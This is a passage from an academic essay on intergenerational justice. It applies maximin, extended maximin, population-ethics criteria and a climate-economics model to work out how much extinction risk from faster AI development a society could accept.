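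Roemer thinks the answer depends on how much early generations would have to give up, so abstract argument cannot settle it. He reports estimates from a model he developed with Humberto Llavador and Joaquim Silvestre. The model has a constant population, uses mostly American data and limits carbon emissions. Welfare in the model depends on consumption, education and leisure, the stock of knowledge, and the state of the natural environment.

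| | Maximin path | Path with 1% annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of generation 1 (year 2000 = 1) | 1.311 | 1.300 |
| Welfare of generation 2 | about 1.31 | about 1.67 |
| Welfare after a century | about 1.31 | about 2.74 |

The first generation would give up slightly less than 1% of its welfare, and the second would gain about 32 times that amount. Only the first generation would be worse off than on the maximin path, and even it would be about 30% better off than people were in 2000. Roemer concedes that such a sacrifice may be acceptable and that maximin is therefore not obviously the better choice. These figures make the poverty objection much stronger, because the extreme trade-off in the example with 4.9 and 5 is fairly realistic, at least in this model.

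Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre, in *A Dynamic Analysis of Human Welfare in a Warming Planet*, therefore use two criteria: maximin and a version that requires welfare to grow. The growth version maximizes the starting level λ, subject to every generation t having welfare of at least λ(1 + g)ᵗ⁻¹, where g is the required growth rate per generation. If g is zero, this is maximin.

Roemer admits having no ethical theory for choosing g. The growth version also fails when welfare has an upper limit. In the running example, welfare never rises above 20, so any positive g eventually requires more than either path can provide, and λ is 0 for both.

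### Speed and caution when AI threatens no one's existence

Suppose AI cannot cause extinction but can change how well later generations live. The slow path is still (10, 20, 20, …), with a discounted score of 40 at the benchmark factor of 0.6. The table compares it with four fast paths, each certain if society chooses it.

| Fast path | Maximin prefers | Benchmark prefers | Overtaking prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
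| (20, 20, 20, …) | Fast | Fast (50) | Fast |
| (20, 11, 11, …) | Fast | Slow (36.5) | Slow |
| (20, 5, 5, …) | Slow | Slow (27.5) | Slow |
| (20, 20, 20, 20, 5, 5, …) | Slow | Fast (45.1) | Slow |

If later generations will be rich anyway, maximin favors the present one. Developing AI slowly would make the first generation the poorest in history, and no benefit to people at 20 could justify that. This is Arrow's argument for negative saving, applied to the pace of AI.

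If AI would eventually leave people at 5, maximin favours caution no matter how far off the decline is, whereas the benchmark accepts a decline that comes after only four generations.

Maximin can also be less cautious than heavy discounting. On the fast path (20, 11, 11, …), the first generation gains 10 and every later generation loses 9, yet maximin favors this path because nobody falls below 10. An analyst who uses maximin should therefore check how much people above the minimum lose. Some hybrid criteria give weight to these losses while still protecting later generations that are poorer than the present one.

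The test under Rawls's principle would be whether these paths leave later generations able to maintain just institutions. A fall from 20 to 11 might pass, but a richer future in which AI had destroyed equal liberties would not.

If the decline is only a risk, maximin needs an additional rule for uncertainty, and the verdict depends heavily on that rule. Suppose the fast path leads to (20, 5, 5, …) with probability q and to endless 20s otherwise. An analyst who maximises the expected level of the worst-off generation compares 10 with 20(1 − q) + 5q, which gives a break-even risk of 66.7%, well above the benchmark's 44.4%. If the analyst instead maximises the lowest level any generation could reach in any outcome, the break-even risk is zero.

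## Whether generations that never exist count as the worst off

Extinction changes how many generations there are, as well as how well they live. If the fast path ends in catastrophe, the first generation has a welfare level of 5 and nobody lives after it. To apply maximin, an analyst has to decide whether to count only that generation's welfare or also assign a welfare level to every generation that could have lived.

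### Leaving missing generations out

The simplest option is to compare only the people who live. Llavador and colleagues do this with an ethical observer who maximises an expected value without knowing how long humanity will last, like the evaluator in Roemer's derivation of the discounted sum. If T generations live, a utilitarian observer values the outcome at the sum of their utilities, u₁ + … + u_T. A maximin observer values it at the lowest of those utilities, so what later generations would have received does not affect the value.

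In the running example, the lowest level on the slow path is 10. On the fast path it is 20 if all goes well and 5 after a catastrophe, so the expected minimum is

20(1 − q) + 5q = 20 − 15q.

The paths tie when q is 10/15, or 66.7%, which is three times the benchmark's 22.2%. A first generation indifferent to its successors would accept the same risk, because no generation is ever worse off than the first, so the minimum always equals the first generation's welfare. For the same reason, adding the background hazard does not change the result.

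In the late catastrophe, the doomed generation lives at 15. The fast path's expected minimum is then 20 − 5q, which is still 15 when q is 100%, so maximin ranks the fast path higher even if extinction is certain. A more cautious analyst, who judges each path by its worst possible outcome, would also choose the fast path, because its worst outcome is 15 and the other path's is 10. In the original example, the fast path's worst outcome is 5, so this analyst would reject it at any risk of catastrophe, but only because a catastrophe would harm the first generation.

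The break-even risks fall if the first generation loses less by going slowly. If it lived at 19 on the slow path, the break-even risk would be 6.7%, or 20% in the late-catastrophe case. The loss of all later generations would still not affect either figure.

Handfield also points out in *A good exit* that, under uncertainty, maximin will almost always count against adding people. New people cannot raise the lowest level that anyone has already reached, but they may be worse off than anyone before them. If everyone so far has lived at level 20 and the next generation has a small chance of living at level 19, it is better under maximin for that generation not to exist.

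### Entering missing generations as 0

The alternative is to give every missing generation a welfare of 0. The catastrophe then becomes (5, 0, 0, …), with a minimum of 0. The expected minimum of the fast path is 20(1 − q), which equals the slow path's 10 when q is 50%. The result is the same for the late catastrophe, since the minimum is 0 whether the last generation has a welfare of 5 or 15. An analyst who judges each path by its worst possible outcome would reject any risk of catastrophe.

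This treatment counts extinction as a disaster, but it cannot rank the two paths once the background hazard is included. Humanity is then certain to end eventually on both paths, so every possible history has missing generations and a minimum of 0. Both paths therefore score 0, whatever the AI risk. Even a constant hazard of one in a billion would have this effect.

Leximin can break such ties between known histories. It ranks (10, 20, 20, 0, 0, …) above (5, 0, 0, 0, …), because some generations gain and none loses. But leximin doesn't give histories numerical scores, so an analyst cannot calculate an expected score under uncertainty.

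Another way to avoid the tie is to stop counting at a fixed date. Suppose the analyst considers only the first forty generations. The chance that background events spare all of them is about 37%, so the slow path scores 3.7 and the fast path scores 7.5(1 − q). The break-even risk is 50% again, and here it would be the same for any cut-off after the first generation. But the analyst would then ignore any danger that a policy poses only to the forty-first and later generations.

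### Giving credit for a longer history

Llavador and colleagues also study an extended maximin, which values an outcome at

(1 + (T − 1)θ) × min(u₁, …, u_T)

where θ lies between 0 and 1. If θ is 0, this is the ordinary minimum among people who live. If θ is 1, it is the minimum multiplied by the number of generations. Roemer notes that this version values the length of human existence, which ordinary maximin does not.

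Without the background hazard, the slow path and the successful fast path last forever, so both have infinite scores for any positive θ. With the hazard, both are expected to last 40 generations. If θ is 1, the slow path then scores 10 × 40 = 400. The fast path scores 20 × 40 = 800 if AI causes no catastrophe and 5 if it does, so the break-even risk is 400/795, or 50.3%.

Even a small θ avoids the most extreme result, in which certain extinction ranks above the slow path. In the late catastrophe, the slow path scores 10(1 + 39θ), which exceeds the 15 from certain extinction when θ is above about 0.013.

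No value of θ brings the break-even risk below 50%, no matter how long humanity could expect to last. Extended maximin multiplies the length of history by its lowest welfare level, so if that level is 10, one generation at 10 lowers the value of a history of a given length as much as forty would. With the same hazard, the undiscounted sum counts that generation's loss only once and gives a break-even risk of 1.3%.

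The same feature distorts choices between known histories. If θ is 1, a history of 21 generations at 20 scores 420, while a history of 40 generations scores 400 if one lives at 10 and the rest at 20. Under this criterion, it would be better for humanity to end 19 generations early than for one generation to live at 10, which is hard to accept because the criterion is meant to value a longer history.

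The table gives the break-even risk under each treatment.

| Treatment of missing generations | Original example | Late catastrophe | Original, with background hazard | Late, with background hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, expected minimum | 66.7% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Left out, worst possible outcome | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Entered as 0, expected minimum | 50% | 50% | Tie at any risk | Tie at any risk |
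| Entered as 0, worst possible outcome | 0 | 0 | Tie at any risk | Tie at any risk |
| Extended maximin, θ = 0.1 | No answer | No answer | 52.7% | 59.0% |
| Extended maximin, θ = 1 | No answer | No answer | 50.3% | 51.0% |

### When the extinction risk can be ignored

Llavador and colleagues also proved a surprising theorem about maximin and extinction. If each generation has the same chance p of being the last, the maximin observer's expected value is, apart from a constant factor,

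u₁ + (1 − p) min(u₁, u₂) + (1 − p)² min(u₁, u₂, u₃) + …

In the growth model with teaching, whenever the utilitarian's expected total is infinite, the best path for the maximin observer is the one that would be best if humanity were certain to last forever. This observer therefore does not favour early generations, even though resources saved for later ones may go to waste. The result also holds for extended maximin.

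The simplified teaching economy that made undiscounted sums so demanding shows why. Each unit of labour spent on teaching gives the next generation 20 units. If every generation spends 5% of its labour on teaching, labour stays at one unit and everyone's welfare is the remaining 0.95.

Suppose the first generation spends only 4% on teaching. Its welfare rises to 0.96, but its successors start with 0.8 units of labour and can sustain welfare of only 0.76. This would raise the expected minimum only if each generation had more than a 95% chance of being the last. If the first generation spends 6%, its successors can sustain 1.14, but the lowest level in history falls to 0.94. The equal path is therefore best at any plausible hazard.

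The risk does matter when investment is unproductive. According to Llavador and colleagues, the utilitarian and the maximin observer recommend the same allocation if people can only share out a fixed stock. On the utilitarian's best path, welfare declines over time because later generations are less likely to exist. The lowest welfare level so far is therefore always the current generation's, which makes the two formulas identical.

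Roemer reports that, in the more detailed model with limits on carbon emissions, the observer can ignore extinction as long as its probability is below 0.24% a year, or about 6% per generation. This threshold is well above the background hazard in the running example.

None of this justifies ignoring the risk from AI, because the theorem assumes the risk is the same on every path. It shows how to divide resources between generations when nobody can affect how long humanity lasts. Suppose two policies both keep everyone who ever lives at a level of 20, but each generation has a 2.5% chance of being the last under the first policy and a 50% chance under the second. Humanity can expect to last 40 generations under the first and two under the second. The expected minimum is 20 for both, so the maximin observer is indifferent. With θ at 1, extended maximin values the first policy at 800 and the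 second at 40.

### Whether existence can be better for the person who exists

Entering missing generations as 0 seems to assume that people who never exist are badly off. Many philosophers reject this because they think existence cannot be better for someone than never existing. Derek Parfit and John Broome both gave versions of this argument. If it is better for Ann to live than never to have lived, then it would have been worse for her if she had never lived. But there would have been no Ann for it to be worse for, so living cannot be better for her than never having lived.

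Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reply that the second step does not follow. For one state to be better for Ann than another, Ann and both states must exist. The states are abstract, so they exist even if they never come about, and Ann exists because she is alive. Her life can therefore be better for her than never existing. If she had never lived, the comparison could not have held, because Ann, one of the three things it relates, would not have existed. So existing can be better for Ann even though never existing would not have been worse for her.

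Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain the comparison by imagining a guardian angel who cares only about Ann. The angel would prefer a good life for her to no life, and no life to a wretched one. Krister Bykvist objects that one outcome can be better for a person than another only if the person has higher welfare in it, and Ann has no welfare level in an outcome without her. They answer that this requirement applies only when the person exists in both outcomes. They admit that their account may be circular, since preferring something for Ann's sake may just mean preferring what is better for her.

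But even if existence can be better for someone, it doesn't follow that people who never exist have a welfare of 0. Melinda Roberts defends this claim by arguing that someone who doesn't exist has no properties, and that an empty set of properties adds up to zero welfare. Matthew Adler tentatively takes a similar position, on which the interests of people who might never exist count. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that "wellbeing presupposes being", and that Roberts contradicts herself by giving a welfare level to someone who has no properties. This reply seems right. Maximin compares welfare levels, and people who don't exist in an outcome have no welfare level in it.

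An analyst could still use 0 to express how bad a missing generation is, without claiming that anyone has that level of welfare. The analyst would then need to defend that number separately. Under maximin, using 0 would give ensuring that the missing generation exists priority over helping a living generation whose welfare is 5.

If maximin leaves out people who never exist, it still protects later generations from bad lives, but it gives no reason to ensure that there are later generations. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe a choice between a future of excellent lives and a future of hellish lives, with entirely different people in each and no effect on anyone alive today. If existence can never be better or worse for a person, and an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, then neither future is better. Maximin avoids this conclusion because it compares welfare levels regardless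 of who has them.

### Complaints from people who never live

Another approach is to consider who could object to a policy. Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals' own reasons can justify rejecting a principle, so nobody can reasonably reject one on the grounds that the world would be better with more happy people in it.

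In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it prevents millions of people from being born, ends civilisation and rational life, causes existing people pain or death, and traumatises them. A contractualist can accept only the last two. People we never create bear no burden, so they cannot reject the principle we followed. *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem* (Finneron-Burns 2016) argues that we owe justification to people who will exist, but not to people who merely could.

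On this view, the first generation can complain about the catastrophe in the running example, because it gets 5 instead of the 10 it would have had on the slow path. Later generations have no complaint. In the late catastrophe, the doomed generation gets 15, more than it would have had on the slow path, which weakens its complaint.

However, a welfare of 15 may be unrealistic for a doomed generation. Handfield, building on work by James Lenman and Samuel Scheffler, argues that extinction is worst for the last generations. Many things people work for, such as a political movement or a field of research, succeed fully only if others carry them on. If the loss of a future lowered the doomed generation's welfare by more than 5, to below 10, the slow path would be better than certain extinction even under maximin with missing people left out.

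Some generation has to be the last, so delaying extinction moves this loss to later people instead of preventing it. Handfield still sees a reason to delay, because the present generation avoids the loss and the people who eventually suffer it would not otherwise have existed.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that contractualists can take merely possible people into account. They reject the most direct way of doing so, which treats never existing as equivalent to a life that is neither good nor bad. On that account, anyone who misses out on a good life is harmed and has a strong reason to object. But almost everything we do affects who is conceived, so somebody could reject almost any principle, a result Beard and Kaczmarek call ethical paralysis.

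Maximin has the same problem if missing generations count as 0. With the background hazard, every path includes at least one generation that never exists, so every path has a minimum of 0 and they all tie. If the analyst listed possible people instead of generations, the paths would tie even without the hazard, because no policy could bring every possible person into existence.

Beard and Kaczmarek prefer an idea from Parfit's last paper, that existing can be good for people without being better for them than never existing. Parfit proposed that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes contain different people. People on the slow path would be glad to be alive, which gives us a reason not to choose a policy under which they never live. Beard and Kaczmarek accuse Finneron-Burns of reducing people's interests to the burdens they bear,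 when people also have an interest in receiving benefits. They add that we can have a reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, so we should also be able to have a reason to create someone whose life would be good.

This is a good reply to the objection that contractualism has no room for merely possible people, but it does not determine how strong their claims are. Beard and Kaczmarek hold that these claims need not be equivalent to those of existing people, and an analyst cannot calculate a break-even risk without knowing how much weaker they are. Maximin cannot represent such claims either, since it depends only on the lowest welfare level and ignores benefits that people miss out on.

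### Valuing humanity itself

Johann Frick agrees that merely possible people have no claim to exist, but argues that extinction is wrong because humanity as a whole is valuable in itself and worth preserving. An analyst could leave missing generations out of the minimum and subtract a separate penalty, V, if AI causes extinction. Without the background hazard, the break-even risk would be 10/(15 + V). A penalty of 10 lowers it from 66.7% to 40%. Lowering it to 1% would require a penalty of 985, about the combined welfare of 49 generations with welfare of 20 each.

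This seems the clearest way to combine maximin with a concern for survival, because it separates fairness between people who live from the value of people existing at all. But almost all the caution would then come from the penalty, which maximin does not justify.

Mogensen (2023) concludes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that valuing humanity as something to preserve gives us less reason to ensure its survival than defenders of this view have claimed. Mogensen also raises a problem for combining the view with the idea that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse.

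The problem starts from an objection by Broome that compares three outcomes. In the first, Ann lives alone with a welfare of 5. In the second, Ann still has 5 and Ben exists with 1. In the third, both have 4. If adding Ben is neutral, the second outcome is no worse than the first. The third is better than the second because it has the same people, perfect equality and more total welfare. The third is therefore no worse than the first, even though Ann has lost 1 and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of Ben.

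Frick accepted this result and gave up the assumption that a bad change plus a neutral one must be bad overall. Mogensen shows that a neutral addition can also cancel a good change. In the first of three outcomes, Ann lives alone with a welfare of 5. In the second, Ann has 6 and Ben has 1. In the third, both have 5. Since adding Ben is neutral, the third outcome is no better than the first. The third is better than the second, so the second cannot be better than the first, even though Ann has gained 1. In the same way, the people added by humanity's survival could cancel the value of that survival.

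Frick later argues that whether one outcome is better than another can depend on what other options are available, and uses this to reject the result in Broome's example. Mogensen doubts that this helps, because such outcomes could also come about without anyone choosing them. The difficulty disappears if additional good lives make the world better, but then the missing generations matter for their own sake, not only as part of humanity.

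### Who takes part in the original position

What Rawls's original position implies about who counts depends on who takes part in it. If the parties are all the people who will ever live, their number and identities depend on the principle they choose. If they are all the people who could ever live, most of them will never exist. If these possible people used maximin and regarded never existing as the worst result, every principle would tie, because some of them would never exist whichever principle they chose.

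Rawls rejected both assemblies as too fanciful, so his parties are contemporaries. In *What We Owe to Future People*, Finneron-Burns (2015) finds that no plausible composition of the original position can deal with future people, and turns to Scanlon's contractualism instead. Finneron-Burns also suggests that extinction might be bad without being unjust, because there would be nobody to whom it was unjust. This is compatible with using maximin to judge fairness and a separate value to judge survival.

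If the parties in the original position know that they exist and use maximin, they care only about the worst life that anyone lives. The break-even risk is then 66.7%, the same as when missing generations are left out.

Rawls requires the parties to choose a principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. This may offer a way to give weight to humanity's survival without including merely possible people. If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right that existing people can say their lives are better for them than never having lived, then existing people would want earlier generations to have avoided extinction.

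But people also owe their existence to many reckless decisions. Finneron-Burns explains that who we are depends partly on which egg and sperm we came from, so even a small change in when our parents conceived would have produced somebody else. If people judged earlier policies by whether those policies led to their own birth, they would have to approve of nearly everything their ancestors did. To avoid this, the parties could ask only that each generation leave successors with good lives, whoever those successors are. But then the parties would again have to explain why it matters that there are successors, and maximin gives them no way to do so.

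## How much a longer human future adds

An analyst who adds up or averages welfare across generations, instead of looking only at the worst-off one, must decide how much each additional generation is worth. Broome observes that total and average utilitarianism differ most over extinction. Extinction removes from the total all the welfare of the people who would have lived, but it may hardly change the average welfare of those who do live.

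### Four ways to value an extra generation

Suppose N generations live, with an average welfare of A. In these terms, the main criteria that Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, define are:

- Total utilitarianism: the score is N × A.
- Average utilitarianism: the score is A.
- Critical-level utilitarianism: the score is N × (A − c), where c is the critical level. An extra generation adds value only if its welfare is above c.
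- Number-dampened utilitarianism: the score is f(N) × A, where f never falls as N grows. If f(N) is N, this is the total, and if f is constant, it is the average. Setting f(N) to Nᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, gives a compromise.

The repugnant conclusion is that for any population, however well off, some larger population would be better even though every life in it is barely worth living. The sadistic conclusion is that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare.

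Total utilitarianism implies the repugnant conclusion. It ranks 8,001 generations at welfare 0.1, which total 800.1, above 40 generations at 20, which total 800. Average utilitarianism avoids this but implies the sadistic conclusion, that adding lives with negative welfare can be better than adding lives with positive welfare. If one generation lives at 20, adding another at −1 lowers the average to 9.5, while adding ten at 1 lowers it to 2.7. Critical-level utilitarianism with a level of 15 also implies the sadistic conclusion, because adding a generation at −1 subtracts 16 from the score and adding two at 5 subtracts 20.

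The compromise Nᵏ still implies the repugnant conclusion, but only with more generations. With k at 0.5, more than 1.6 million generations at 0.1 outweigh the forty generations at 20. Number-dampened utilitarianism avoids the conclusion only if f has an upper limit. Bossert and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of criteria, every criterion that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic conclusion, as long as inequality within a group stops mattering once enough other people are added. The class includes rank-discounted criteria with a critical level.

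In *Population axiology*, Greaves describes the resulting dilemma for critical-level views. If the critical level c is low, a huge population with lives just above c is better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which is nearly the repugnant conclusion. If c is high, creating miserable people can be better than creating people with fairly good lives.

Choosing a criterion mainly because it avoids the repugnant conclusion may be a mistake. Twenty-nine philosophers and economists, including Broome, Ord and Asheim, agreed in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021) that an adequate theory need not avoid it. Some of them argue that intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable, and others that the populations involved may never be a practical option. For a choice about AI, the critical level seems more important, because it determines how much is lost when good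 lives never happen.

### The running example over forty generations

An average depends on how long history lasts, so suppose that humanity lasts exactly forty generations unless AI ends it first.

| Criterion | Slow path | Fast path, no catastrophe | Catastrophe | Break-even risk | Break-even risk, late catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 790 | 800 | 5 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Number-dampened, k = 0.5 | 124.9 | 126.5 | 5 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
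| Number-dampened, k = 0.1 | 28.6 | 28.9 | 5 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Average | 19.75 | 20 | 5 | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Total with a critical level of 15 | 190 | 200 | −10 | 4.8% | 5.0% |

In the original example, the acceptable risk is almost as low under the average as under the total. But the catastrophe scores badly on the average because the doomed generation lives at 5, not because 39 generations are missing. If that generation lives at 15 instead, the acceptable risk triples under the average and barely changes under the total.

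A critical level of 15 raises the break-even risk because each lost generation with a welfare level of 20 counts for only 5. The break-even risk is very sensitive to the critical level, rising from 2.5% at a critical level of 10 to 18.5% at 19 and 66.7% at 20. At a critical level of 20, later generations add nothing, so the analyst accepts as much risk as a first generation that ignores its successors. If later generations had a welfare level of 14, their existence would count as a loss under a critical level of 15.

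Replacing the fixed horizon with the background hazard of 2.5% per generation leaves the figures for the total and the critical level unchanged, but it raises the average's break-even risk to 6.3%, or 18.9% in the late catastrophe. The average's figure rises because some histories then last only a few generations, and in those the first generation's low welfare on the slow path lowers the average substantially.

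The example also assumes a constant population. Growiec and Prettner show that permanent population growth would make the expected total infinite unless the hazard outweighed that growth.

### Why an average can favour a short, rich history

An extra generation raises the average only if it is better off than the average so far. Four generations at 20 followed by extinction average 20, so they rank above the slow path, which averages 19.75 over forty generations. A single generation at 20 would also rank above it. Extended maximin also ranks some shorter histories above longer ones, but it at least counts length in a history's favor.

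*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) gives an example with ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1. Judged by average welfare, raising them all to 2 is better than adding any number of new people at 1.5.

But they also argue that this indifference to numbers largely disappears when the average includes everyone who has ever lived. Suppose Z people exist whatever we do, with an average welfare of m. Adding n people with an average welfare of a changes the overall average by n(a − m)/(Z + n). If Z is much larger than n, this change is nearly proportional to n(a − m), which is the added people's score under critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of m.

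About 100 billion humans have ever lived, more than ten times the number alive today. If past people count as ten extra generations, the average's break-even risk in the late catastrophe falls from 5% to 1.4% if their welfare was 0, or to 2.7% if it was 10. Tarsney and Thomas also include animals. They estimate that at least 660 million billion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, probably with an average welfare close to zero. With that many included, the average would give almost the same answer as the total.

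One could reply that only people whom our choices can still affect should count. Tarsney and Thomas object that two planners at different dates, each averaging over the future from their own date, can then end up with an outcome both consider worse than one they could have reached together. Including prehistoric mammals in the average avoids this problem, but then their welfare affects how much AI risk to accept, which is odd. This seems a good reason to avoid averages when extinction is possible.

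### A climate model in which policy changes the risk of extinction

The closest worked precedent for the AI choice comes from climate economics. *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020) compares climate policies that change both consumption and the chance of extinction. The details below come mainly from the 2017 working paper, *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*.

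If history ends after generation T, its score is

Nᵏ⁻¹ × {n₁[u(c₁) − u(c̄)] + n₂[u(c₂) − u(c̄)] + … + n_T[u(c_T) − u(c̄)]}

where N is the number of people who ever live, nₜ the size of generation t and cₜ its consumption per person. The function u(c) is c¹⁻ᵑ/(1 − η), and the paper calls η inequality aversion. The threshold c̄ is a level of consumption, and the population parameter k, which the paper calls β, sets the value of numbers. With k at 1, the formula is critical-level utilitarianism with c̄ as the critical level, and with k at 0 it is the average. The researchers rank policies by their expected score, with no pure time preference.

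A generation's weight is therefore the sum, over all histories long enough to include it, of each history's probability times Nᵏ⁻¹. When k is 1, the weight equals the generation's chance of existing, as in Roemer's derivation. When k is lower, later generations get a weight below their chance of existing, because they live only in long histories, where each person is a smaller share of the total.

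Méjean and colleagues set the threshold at $2.70 a day, or about $985 a year. With η at 2, someone consuming $40,000 a year would then value a year of life at about 40 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's paper. This low threshold is partly why survival is important in the results.

In the model, policy affects extinction risk through temperature. The yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%, Stern's figure, plus b for each degree of warming above 1 °C. The tested values of b range from zero to 1%. If warming stays at 2 °C for a century, humanity's chance of surviving the century is 89% when b is 0.01%, 82% when b is 0.1% and 33% when b is 1%.

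The paper compares three policies: business as usual, and emission cuts that limit warming to 3 °C or to 2 °C. A model of the economy and the climate calculates consumption and temperature under each. Cutting emissions lowers consumption early on and reduces damage to output later. To find out what drives each choice, the researchers change only the consumption path or only the extinction risk and recalculate the scores.

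With k at 1 and η at 2, the 3 °C policy is better than business as usual at every positive b tested, even one in ten million, and even if the model leaves out ordinary climate damage. If warming does not affect extinction, the policy is worth its cost only because of the ordinary damage it prevents. Under the average, ordinary damage can also change the choice between these two policies, but only when b is at most about three in a million.

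At one in ten million, two extra degrees of warming would shorten humanity's expected thousand years by about ten weeks. Even this small loss is enough because future people in the model are far richer than the threshold. With η at 2, they lose little welfare by consuming slightly less, and ten weeks of everyone's existence is worth more.

The table gives the best of the three policies when the model includes ordinary damage.

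| Population parameter and extinction risk | η up to 1 | η of 1.5 or 2 | η of 2.5 | η of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any k, warming does not affect extinction | 2 °C | 3 °C | 3 °C | Business as usual |
| k = 0, b of three in a million | 2 °C | 3 °C | 3 °C | 3 °C |
| k = 0.1, b of three in a million | 2 °C | 3 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| k = 1, b of three in a million | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |

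Giving more weight to population size favours stricter policies, but greater inequality aversion can favour either stricter or looser ones. A higher η reduces the welfare lost by cutting emissions, but it also reduces the value of adding rich generations. In the third row, as η rises, the value of survival falls faster than the welfare loss from the policy at first, and then more slowly. When b is 0.01% or more, the 2 °C policy is best for every k and η in the paper's main comparisons.

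*When opposites attract*, a follow-up by the same researchers, compares 250 limits on total carbon emissions. With k at 0.5 and η at 2.5, a b of one in ten million lowers the best limit from 4,600 to 2,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. But if b reaches 10%, looser limits become better again, because future generations are so unlikely to exist that people today may as well consume more. *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023) also finds strict policies best at both low and high inequality aversion if a catastrophe would sharply reduce population and consumption.

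No data exist for estimating b, and the researchers call their values illustrative. Their results show that a very small effect on extinction can determine the best policy, but not that warming has such an effect.

### What carries over to AI

The method carries over well to AI policy. An analyst can describe each policy by its paths of consumption and extinction risk, score both together, and then change one at a time to see which decides the result. The warning about short horizons also applies. Méjean and colleagues find that their model has to cover at least 10,000 years, because stopping earlier can wrongly favour business as usual. If the running example stopped after four generations, the total's break-even risk would be 13.3% instead of 1.3%.

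In the climate model, warming raises the yearly risk gradually over a long period, whereas the running example has a single gamble in the first generation. This difference in timing affects the average most. If the catastrophe struck the tenth generation instead, after nine generations at 20, the average's break-even risk would rise from 1.7% to 16.7%, while the total's would rise only from 1.3% to 1.6%. An analyst who copies the climate model's gradual hazard could therefore set the average's break-even risk far too high for an early AI catastrophe.

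The possible gain from AI is also much larger. Climate damage in the model stays below a tenth of output until 2150, while Growiec and Prettner consider AI-driven growth of 30% a year. Lowering η from 2 to 1.5 cuts the delay that would make certain extinction acceptable to their planner from 379 years to 196. The finding that survival outweighs consumption may therefore not hold for AI, especially if η is low. But a high η would favour speed if fast AI mainly helped poor people alive today, and caution if it mainly made rich later generations richer.

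Finally, climate economists have standard damage functions, which convert warming into lost output. Méjean and colleagues use one equivalent to the one in Nordhaus's model. AI has no agreed function that converts the speed of development into economic harm. This may matter less than it seems, because lost output rarely decided the climate results once the model included an effect of warming on extinction risk. The more important unknown is how much slowing AI development would reduce the chance of extinction, and the climate model has no data on the equivalent effect of warming either.

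## Sustainable preferences: giving weight to both the present and the far future

Under discounted utilitarianism, the welfare of a few early generations can determine how two paths rank, while the long-run average ignores those generations. Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, set out to exclude both kinds of criteria. The remaining criteria, called sustainable preferences, add a separately weighted term for the far future to an ordinary discounted sum. In the running example, this term can greatly lower the acceptable risk, but it has no effect if humanity is certain to end some day.

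### Two kinds of dictatorship

Welfare must lie between fixed limits, here 0 and 20. As before, a criterion is a dictatorship of the present if, for each strict ranking it makes, there is a finite date after which no change in welfare can alter that ranking. It is a dictatorship of the future if changing the welfare of any finite number of early generations can never alter a strict ranking. A sustainable preference is a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and is neither kind of dictatorship.

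Every discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present. With the benchmark factor of 0.6, the generations after the Kth can add at most 20 × (0.6ᴷ + 0.6ᴷ⁺¹ + …) = 50 × 0.6ᴷ to a stream's score. This limit shrinks towards zero as K grows, so it eventually falls below any lead that one stream has over another. It falls below the successful fast path's lead over the slow path after four generations. A lower discount rate only delays this. At Stern's rate, the fast path would still rank higher even if it ended in extinction after generation 174, about 4,350 years from now, while the slow path continued at 20 forever.

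Long-run averages and limits fail the other test, because they ignore any change to finitely many generations.

Chichilnisky shows that several other criteria also do not qualify. Ramsey's method and overtaking leave some pairs of paths unranked. Maximin violates strong Pareto, as does Chichilnisky's own criterion from the 1970s, which ranks paths by how soon they meet basic needs.

### Adding a term for the far future

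One might expect another impossibility theorem here. But Chichilnisky, in *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997), points out that a dictatorship of the present plus a dictatorship of the future is neither. With a fixed number of generations, we could give them declining weights and then give the last one some extra weight. In an endless stream, the far future takes the place of the last generation. If we rescale the discounted sum to one generation's welfare, the criterion is

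α × (1 − β)(u₁ + βu₂ + β²u₃ + …) + (1 − α) × φ(u)

where α lies between 0 and 1, and φ is a tail term that no change to finitely many generations can affect. If welfare settles down to some level, φ is that level.

Chichilnisky proved that every sustainable preference is a sum of this kind if it is continuous in the sup topology and if trade-offs between generations do not depend on how well off those generations are. The weights in the first part must be positive and have a finite sum, but they need not fall by a constant factor. Without the condition on trade-offs, other rules, including sustainable discounted utilitarianism, can avoid both dictatorships.

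The tail term is harder to define when welfare never approaches a fixed level. It uses what mathematicians call a purely finitely additive measure, which gives a weight to every set of generations. If two sets have no generations in common, their combined weight is the sum of their weights. Any finite set of generations has a weight of 0, but all generations together have a weight of 1.

These conditions allow many different measures. *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects* (Lauwers, 2010) shows this with the generations whose number begins with the digit 1 (the 1st, the 10th to 19th, the 100th to 199th and so on). Their share of all generations so far falls to one-ninth at generations 9, 99 and 999, and rises to about five-ninths at generations 199 and 1,999. Depending on the measure, this set can have any weight from 1/9 to 5/9. If these generations lived at 20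 and everyone else at 10, the tail term could be anything from 11.1 to 15.6.

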